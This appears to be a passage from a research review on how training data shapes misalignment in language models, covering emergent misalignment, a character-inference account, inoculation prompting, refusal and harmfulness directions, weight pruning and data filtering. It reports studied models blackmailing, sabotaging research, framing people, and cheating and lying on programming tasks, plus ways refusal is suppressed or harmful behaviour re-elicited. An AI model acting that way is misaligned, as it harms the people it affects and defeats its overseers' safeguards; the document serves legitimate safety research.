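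Removing discussion of AI nearly halved the rate of misalignment on the other questions, which is better evidence that ordinary web text contributes to misalignment. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, and Tice and colleagues replaced the missing documents with repeats of other text, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes lowered the rate.

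Post-training reduced the differences without removing them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about aligned AI. Even the model trained on text about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of a bad behaviour if it has seen more of that behaviour early on. But they did find lasting increases in misalignment when they added documents about misaligned AI only towards the end of pretraining.

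The study trained only one model for each kind of text, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over many steps. But the largest effect is hard to attribute to chance, because it appeared on both sets of questions and persisted after post-training.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried something similar with larger models and more demanding tests. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but in a scenario like the one with Kyle, the training reduced the model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

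They also compared several sets of conversations for training Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misconduct in three tests in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Added training | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
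| Similar scenarios, in which the assistant also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right choice in nearly the same situation had little effect, but examples that also explained the choice had a large one. Training on conversations in which the assistant gave advice worked as well as the largest set of scenarios and used a small fraction of the text, even though the user, not the assistant, was tempted to do wrong in those conversations. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader audit.

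Conversations about ethical dilemmas did little to reduce misconduct unless the assistant's advice was good. In the last step of preparing that advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent, barely below the starting rate.

### Reading about other people's misconduct

There is little evidence on whether training a model on descriptions of other people doing harm makes it inclined to do harm itself. Pretraining includes a great deal of text about crime and cruelty, and most language models don't behave like criminals afterwards. Post-training could be suppressing such a disposition, but one of Wang's comparisons suggests it isn't. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, without training it to refuse harmful requests, scored 7 per cent on misalignment. Its bad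 answers fell in a few narrow areas, the most serious of which was suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, and it showed no general malice. However, this version had still been trained to act as a helpful assistant, so the comparison doesn't show what pretraining alone would do.

Vetter and colleagues came closest to testing descriptions directly. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many about fictional villains, domination and abuse. For each document, they wrote a question it could answer. After removing clutter such as web formatting, they trained models to reply to each question with its document.

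This hardly made the models misaligned. The highest rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Vetter and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers from the same documents. Training on these produced rates of up to 10.8 per cent, with far fewer incoherent answers. The content of the documents mattered, because questions and answers based on randomly chosen documents had a weaker effect (4.0 per cent instead of 10.4 in Gemma 3).

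The documents appeared as the assistant's own replies, so this isn't quite a test of reading about others. Web pages are also strange replies, and training on them left some models mostly incoherent. The low rates might mean that descriptions of villains are harmless, or that the models had become too incoherent to show any consistent character.

A better experiment would train separate models on different accounts of the same fraud. In one account, the assistant would describe the fraud as its own. In another, the fraud would be somebody else's, and in a third, the narrator would also condemn it. Before comparing the models' behaviour, researchers could check that they had all learned equally well how the fraud works.

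Some experiments on AI conduct are relevant to the third version. In many of the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote about aligned AI, the system considers a harmful action and explains why it won't take it. These documents describe the harmful option in some detail, yet training on them greatly reduced misaligned choices. Condemning the conduct probably matters in descriptions of people too, but the effect may not be as large.

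### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues suggest that such different kinds of training affect behaviour because the assistant is one more character whose traits the model has to infer. Each training example is evidence about those traits. If the assistant inserts a security flaw into a program without being asked, it is more likely to be malicious, careless or joking than a competent and honest helper. Training therefore shifts the model towards characters who would write such a reply, and those characters behave badly in other situations too.

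A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 1 per cent to the assistant being malicious, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as an honest one to write a certain reply. After one such reply, the probability is

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. A second independent reply of the same kind would raise it to about 50 per cent, and a third to 91.

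If the user asks for insecure code, an honest assistant might be just as likely to write it as a malicious one. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 1 per cent however many examples the model sees. This explains why the explicit request made such a difference. Marks and colleagues compare training on requested insecure code to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

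The account also predicts that forbidding the bad behaviour should make matters worse if the model learns it anyway, because only a fairly bad character would cheat when clearly told not to. This happened in an Anthropic study of cheating on programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on good replies reduced misconduct more when the instructions before them told the assistant to stop at nothing, presumably because it takes a better character to behave well under those instructions.

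Some of the most persuasive evidence involves no misconduct. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. The two behaviours have little in common, except that a late nineteenth-century writer would have shown both.

Reasoning models sometimes name the character. After Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning referred more often to personas other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy" one. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, a 2026 study, found that models described themselves as worse as they became misaligned, and as better again as further training reversed the change. This is consistent with the finding that models predict their own behaviour poorly, because a large change in character is easier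 to register than how often they will give in to a user who disagrees.

### Where the calculation fails

The calculation also applies to training data that mixes good and bad answers. Suppose a careful adviser gives bad advice 5 per cent of the time and a malicious one 50 per cent. A bad answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, and a good answer multiplies them by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. Overall, the data raises the odds of malice only if more than about 22 per cent of the answers are bad.

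Wang and colleagues did find something like a threshold. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code the share had to reach three-quarters. The account can explain the difference if honest programmers make security mistakes more often than honest advisers give dangerous medical advice. But different guesses about how often each character errs would let it explain many other thresholds, so the match is weak evidence for it.

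Two other results don't fit the calculation. The feature for questionable characters was already more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, a proportion that should have favoured the careful adviser. And training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, but further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. If every example counted as independent evidence, 120 secure examples could not outweigh 6,000 insecure ones.

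Training evidently doesn't add up evidence in this way. It changes a model less once the model has learned to give the desired reply, and recent examples can undo the effect of earlier ones. The helpful assistant may also remain easy to recover after thousands of bad examples, because post-training established it firmly. The account is more useful for predicting which way an example will push a model than how far.

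### Could something simpler explain it?

Training might change behaviour broadly without the model inferring anything about a speaker. One proposal is that broad misalignment is an easy solution for training to find. To give bad medical advice but still answer well on other subjects, a model has to learn both the bad advice and when not to give it. Giving bad answers everywhere may require a smaller change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules to find a narrower solution, but found no convincing case in which a model learned the bad examples equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

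This proposal is compatible with the character account, which offers a reason why the broad solution is easy. A model that already represents malicious characters only needs to use one. On its own, the proposal explains the bird case less well, because "be bad everywhere" doesn't lead to a belief about the number of states.

Another explanation relies on the geometry of features. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If the feature for insecure code had a cosine of 0.3 with one for cruelty, moving the model 10 units along the first would also move it 3 units along the second, even if the two were otherwise unrelated. Vetter and colleagues cite work that found more emergent misalignment when the features of the training data lay closer to toxic ones. The character account would also predict this if the features lie close together because the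 same sorts of people write insecure code and say cruel things.

The effect of an explicit request also has a simpler explanation. A model that is asked for insecure code is already fairly likely to write it, so training on that reply changes the model less. A reply that goes against the instructions is more surprising and causes a larger change. Surprise could account for the size of all these effects, but not for their direction. Training on a very surprising reply that good and bad characters are equally likely to give, such as one written entirely in capital letters, would help to separate the two explanations. If only surprise mattered, this training could change the model's conduct a good deal, whereas the character account predicts no moral change.

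Harmful training may also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes training a model on harmful examples while preserving the answers it gives to questionnaires when playing various characters. If the assistant still became malicious, such damage couldn't fully explain the change.

Many studies look for the responsible features only after a model has become misaligned, which makes it hard to tell causes from symptoms. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by identifying a set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, then testing their effect against random directions. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activity on the test questions before harmful training helped predict which answers would become misaligned afterwards. Both results suggest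 that how a model misbehaves depends partly on what it learned earlier, though neither shows that this earlier learning took the form of complete characters.

### Why doesn't good training spread as easily?

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), one of the people behind the character account, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So even if a few thousand bad examples can make a model malicious in general, a few thousand good ones may not make it good in general.

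The character account can explain some of this. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone in a test may be honest in general, or it may only have learned what to do in scenarios of this type. Both would give the same reply, so the example hardly favours one over the other. A reply that explains why blackmail is wrong is better evidence of general honesty. This fits the much larger effect that Kutasov and colleagues found when they added reasons. The account also fits the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

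But the account would have to include more than a single assistant with a single set of traits. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's study of cheating, standard safety training made the model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when programming. Post-training may give the assistant good traits in the contexts it covers, while the model falls back on other characters elsewhere.

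A critic could reply that a model with a different character for each context is hard to distinguish from one that has no character and has simply learned separate habits. Proponents of the account therefore need to predict which training examples will affect behaviour in other contexts and which won't. Before any fine-tuning, researchers could ask a model how likely various characters would be to write each reply, and use the answers to predict how the model will behave after training on that reply. If those predictions failed, talk of characters would be little more than a convenient way to describe known results.

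## Can a model understand harm without being able or inclined to produce it?

A bank might want a model that can spot a fraudulent invoice and explain what is wrong with it, but can't write a convincing one. Ordinary pretraining makes this hard, because a language model that can predict such an invoice can usually write it too. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two abilities. Some methods target the model's knowledge of harm, some its capacity to cause harm, and others its disposition to do so.

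| Method | Reduces, if it works | Leaves in place, if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the loss on harmful text | Capacity | Knowledge |
| Adding toxic text, then steering | Disposition | Knowledge |
| Labelling harmful text or reframing the instructions | Disposition | Knowledge and capacity |
| Removing weights | Capacity | Knowledge |
| Filtering the training data | Knowledge and capacity | Unrelated abilities |

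### Reading harmful text without learning to write it

The usual training loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to it. Training therefore makes every token in the data more likely, including the insults. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, keep harmful text in the data but don't train the model to produce it. A classifier first marks each token as low-risk or high-risk, and the loss for a document becomes

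loss = −[ Σ log p over low-risk tokens + Σ f over high-risk tokens ]

They tried two choices of f. The masked version sets f to 0, so the model's prediction of a high-risk token doesn't affect the loss. The unlikelihood version sets f to log(1 − p), which penalises the model for expecting the token. The table shows the loss for a single high-risk token.

| Loss | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.9 | Direct effect on p |
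|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.61 | 0.11 | Raises it |
| Masked | 0 | 0 | None |
| Unlikelihood | 0.22 | 2.30 | Lowers it |

The model still reads the high-risk tokens. Suppose somebody on a forum insults nurses and the next person replies, "My sister works nights on a cancer ward, so shut up." The reply counts towards the loss, and it is easier to predict if the model has understood the insult. In Arad and colleagues' terms, this training should still build input features that respond to insults, but should be less likely to build output features that lead the model to write them. But Wang and colleagues didn't look for such features.

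They tested the method on OLMo 1B, a small open model whose developers had already filtered most toxic text from its data. They trained it from a late stage of pretraining on another 4 billion tokens, about 5 per cent of which came from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. They measured toxic writing by having each model complete 2,000 openings from a standard test and scoring the results automatically. They measured recognition by fitting a simple classifier to the activity in the model's last layer and checking how well it separated toxic comments from others.

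The model trained on the Reddit text in the ordinary way wrote the most toxic text. The model not trained on the Reddit text wrote the least, but was also the worst at recognising toxicity. Both new losses produced models that recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained one and wrote much less of it. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain came from the toxic sentences.

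The separation was incomplete. When Wang and colleagues increased the toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, the masked model's output became somewhat more toxic, though much less so than under the standard loss. The classifier may have missed some toxic sentences, and many of the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. The unlikelihood loss made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, as if it had learned to avoid the way people write on Reddit.

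In another experiment, they trained the model on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk.

| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Standard loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked loss | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood loss | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied names from the questions. The models trained with the new losses wrote "he" or "she" instead and still gave many of the right facts.

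These experiments measured what the models usually write, which is better evidence about disposition than about capacity. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether attacking or retraining the models could make them produce toxic text. They also trained only one small model with the new losses, and only briefly. As in Walsh and Barkett's gambling experiment, the model may not use the information that a classifier can read from its activity.

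### Adding toxic text to make toxicity easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, kept the standard loss and deliberately added toxic text. They pretrained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch on the same clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent. They then steered the models away from toxicity while the models generated text. In the table, toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

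| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. The best proportion of 4chan data was ten per cent. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

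Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between features. A model trained on little toxic text is unlikely to give toxicity its own direction, so steering away from toxicity also disturbs other features that share that direction. They tested the idea in a tiny network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. A rare feature overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the feature became more common in the data.

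A second test of toxicity gave more modest results. Weak steering again worked better on the 4chan model, which scored 20.1, compared with 24.8 for the clean model. But the 4chan text no longer helped when steering reduced both models' ordinary ability by about the same amount. The clean model under strong steering scored 13.3 with a loss of 2.88, and the 4chan model under medium steering scored 14.3 with a loss of 2.85.

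The benefit extends beyond steering. After training on an AI model's preferences between replies, the clean model had a toxicity of 38.9 and the 4chan model had 27.5. Tice and colleagues similarly suggested, in the case of misaligned AI, that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model whose earlier training data included more of it.

None of this removes the capacity for harm. Under an automated attack, the unsteered models produced harmful output about 80 per cent of the time, regardless of their training data. Strong steering reduced this to 46 per cent for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the other. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also turn the steering off.

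### Telling the model what it is learning from

Developers can instead label the harmful text. In one version, every post in the training data comes with a sentence that labels it as toxic or non-toxic. When people later use the model, the developer starts its output with the non-toxic label. The model has learned to write both kinds of text, and the label determines which kind it produces.

Li and colleagues compared this method with their own, along with a version that uses a numerical toxicity score. On the test in the table above, the labels cut toxicity from 41.4 to about 20. On the other test, they reduced it only slightly, from 31.2 to 30.1 with sentences and 28.3 with scores. Wang and colleagues object that such a model has still learned to write the harmful text, so an attacker who can change the label can make the model produce that text.

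Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to later training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. When they added an instruction during training saying that the model always speaks Spanish, and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already made Spanish answers likely, training did less to make Spanish the model's default.

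The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues began each bad training example with an instruction telling the model that it was a malicious assistant. When they removed the instruction after training, the models showed far less broad misbehaviour than models trained without it. Explicitly requesting insecure code has a similar effect. The instruction has to describe the bad behaviour, since one with similar wording that didn't mention the coding errors had no effect. The models still wrote insecure code, so inoculation reduced the broader misbehaviour but didn't remove the behaviour they were trained on.

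Choosing a suitable instruction can be hard. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, rewarded a model for answers that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training kept almost all of the playfulness but removed almost all of the brevity. But if an instruction draws out more of a trait than the training rewards, it can push the model away from that trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to draw out harmful traits often failed to produce them at all, possibly because the model refused.

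A model can also seem to have lost a harmful behaviour when it has only learned to limit it to certain conditions. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated a 7-billion-parameter model against five kinds of bad advice. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no special instruction, but 48.1 per cent of the time when the instruction from training was restored. Inoculation had nearly removed the model's inclination to give such answers in ordinary circumstances, while leaving its ability to give them intact.

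Other instructions also brought the behaviour back, including some that sound harmless. In Tan's experiments, telling a model that it wrote secure code could make it misbehave. Kwon and colleagues found that such effects depend less on an instruction's wording than on the activity it causes in the model. The closer that activity was to the activity during training, the more misalignment returned, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording. These are only correlations, but they suggest that developers who check a few obviously dangerous instructions will miss others that put the model in the same state.

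### Recognising harm and refusing to help

An assistant that refuses to help with a poisoning may know that poisoning is harmful, or it may have learned to decline certain requests without judging harm at all. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this difference in models' activity. At the last word of a request, activity depended mostly on whether the request was harmful, even when the model then wrongly refused or complied. Just before the reply, activity depended on whether the model was about to refuse.

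Steering a harmless request along either direction made the models refuse it. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Steering towards harmfulness tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal usually left it at "No", as though the model still classified the request as harmless.

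The second result has another possible explanation. A reader of the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* noticed that "No" also counted as the refusal answer in this test. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work by favouring the words models use to refuse. If so, it could have produced "No" even if the model's judgement had changed. Repeating the test with "No" as the answer for a harmful request would settle this. The harmfulness direction did change the answer, so that result doesn't have the same problem.

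Knowledge of harm evidently doesn't stop a model from producing it. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained strong, and that retraining models to accept harmful requests barely affected the harmfulness signal. They used that signal to build a detector, which in one model identified 75 per cent of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8 per cent for a separate model designed for the job.

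*HARC* (2026) uses a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness direction to the refusal direction, to make a model that recognises harm more likely to refuse. The paper also reports that some attacks suppress the harmfulness signal, which would make a detector based on that signal less reliable.

### Removing the ability to give harmful answers

Refusal works much like the gate that may keep a monkey's hand still while it watches somebody else reach. The capacity remains behind it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried to find and remove the capacity itself. They collected harmful answers from each model and gave every weight a score:

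score = weight × gradient of the loss on the harmful answers

A weight's score is its value multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus its score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answers less likely. Orgad and colleagues set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

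The table shows the effect on two models. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and another model graded the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests it called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests it called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
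| Explanations of why a request is harmful | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

Harmful answers almost disappeared, and the models kept most of their ability to recognise and explain harm. However, the Llama model called nearly a third of harmless requests harmful. Both models now refused almost every request for an explanation, so the researchers had to get past the refusals to grade the explanations. The Llama model also refused 70 per cent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2 per cent.

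More refusals can't account for the whole effect, because models that were unable to refuse often produced repetitive or incoherent text where they would once have given a harmful answer. Removing randomly chosen weights of similar size did almost nothing. The method can't isolate every ability. It failed with factual knowledge, because removing the weights for trivia damaged harmful answers roughly in proportion.

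The weights for one kind of harm overlapped with those for others. Removing weights that the researchers had found using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, which require different knowledge. The weights may therefore support something more general than skill at any one harmful task, such as complying with the kind of request the model has learned to refuse. That would also explain why the damage spread to financial advice, since models learn to refuse some financial questions.

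### Two abilities that fail separately

If damage to a brain impairs one ability and spares another, the impaired one may just be harder. Neurologists are more confident that the two abilities are separate when they also find a patient with the opposite pattern. The two patterns together are called a double dissociation. Orgad and colleagues found one in language models, between refusing requests and giving harmful answers. Removing the weights for harmful answers left the models able to refuse. Removing a different set of weights cut the Llama model's refusal rate from 85 to 6 per cent and left it able to give harmful answers.

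Refusal was less separate from understanding. Removing refusal in one way made the Qwen model give fluent but absurd explanations. For example, the model objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" might mean software from pirate ships.

The ability to give harmful answers became more separate from other abilities during training. The table shows how much of OLMo-3 7B's harmfulness the researchers could remove at each stage without lowering its score on trivia questions by more than 10 percentage points.

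| After this stage of training | Reduction when the model could still refuse | Reduction when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47% | Not tested |
| Practice on long documents | 78% | Not tested |
| Imitating example replies | 82% | 39% |
| Learning to prefer some replies to others | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After pretraining, harmful and ordinary writing were much more entangled in the model than they were later. Once it had learned to imitate replies, much of the apparent separation between them came from refusal. Only after it had learned from preferences could the researchers remove most harmful answers without relying on refusal. The comparison doesn't prove that safety training caused the change, because each stage also added other kinds of training. But a result from a Mistral model that could follow instructions and had no explicit safety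 training supports that explanation, as its harmful answers fell by only 40 per cent when it couldn't refuse.

Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment. They trained a copy of a model on bad advice, found the weights that supported its answers, and removed those weights from the original. When they then trained the original on bad advice, it still learned to give bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. This often worked even when the two sets of advice covered different fields. Removing the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally. A model's ability to comply with harmful requests and its tendency to misbehave without them therefore seem to depend on partly different weights.

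The removal was also largely reversible, since most of the harmful generation returned after the researchers retrained the pruned models on a small number of harmful examples. The recovered answers were less useful to a would-be criminal, and some were laid out like instructions but contained nothing usable. But so little retraining could hardly have taught the models about so many kinds of harm from scratch, so the knowledge must have survived and the models relearned how to express it.

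### Leaving the text out

A model can't recover knowledge from a few examples if it never had that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon from the training data. The models' general abilities were unaffected, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens meant to restore the missing knowledge.

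Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small aren't dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a harmful subject. When they blanked out individual medical tokens in the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two medical exams.

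They also tried masking the loss on medical tokens while leaving them visible, as Wang and colleagues did with toxic ones, which provides the missing test of how well that method resists retraining. Restoring full medical ability took about four times as much text when the tokens had been blanked out as when they had been left visible with the loss masked. Seeing medical text without being trained to predict it evidently leaves a model closer to being able to produce it.

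Filtered models could still recognise the subject they had missed. A simple classifier could pick out medical tokens from their activity almost as well as from an ordinary model's. The model trained on blanked-out text also learned to refuse medical questions. It refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training, and refused no more of the other questions.

This knowledge is shallow. The filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, and Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were mainly separating familiar text from unfamiliar text, much as someone who can't read Russian can still tell that a page is in Russian. This doesn't work for toxicity, because people insult each other with words that also appear in the harmless sentences the model was trained on. That may be why earlier studies found that filtering toxic text made models worse at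 recognising it.

Filtering may also be less effective for skills that a model can build from permitted material. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves an ability without directly containing knowledge of the subject. For example, much of hacking is reading code and finding mistakes in it, which a good programming model must be able to do anyway.

Filtering also does not stop somebody who has the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Retraining it on those genomes improved some of the abilities the developers had wanted to limit.

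### When the explanation is the harm

Toxic language does harm mainly through its wording. A model can report that a comment insults nurses without repeating the insult, so it can understand toxic language without producing it. Dangerous instructions, however, do harm through the information in them, and an accurate explanation of them passes that information on.

Dangerous knowledge and toxicity may also need different treatment inside a model. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to remove both from trained models. A method designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6 to 24 per cent.

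Some of the successes described above depend on the harm being in the wording. The models that learned about invented authors withheld the names but gave out the facts. If the facts had been the dangerous part, those correct answers would have been failures. Orgad's pruned models could explain why a request was harmful, but that doesn't require knowing how to carry it out. A person who has never heard of any specific poison can still explain that poisoning somebody might kill them.

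The forensic accountant has to know much more. To find a fraud, the accountant must understand why the invoices stay below a certain sum and what the shell company is for. If a model explained this to an auditor, the same explanation would work equally well for a fraudster. Making it vaguer would protect the bank from the fraudster, but the bank would also lose the auditor's help.

Even a model that only gives verdicts can help to produce what it judges. A thief who can only test complete codes on a four-digit lock may need 10,000 attempts, but one who can check each digit separately needs at most 40. Similarly, a model that couldn't write a plan for a fraud but could reliably identify the step that would fail might guide somebody to a plan that works. A model that only classified plans as harmful or not would reveal much less, because it would give the same verdict on plans that work and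 plans that don't.

Developers may have to decide who can use knowledge of this kind instead of trying to make it harmless. As an alternative to filtering, the study of protein models describes producing two versions of a model, one with the dangerous capability for trusted users and one without it. The first version could still do harm, so its safety would depend on who had access to it.
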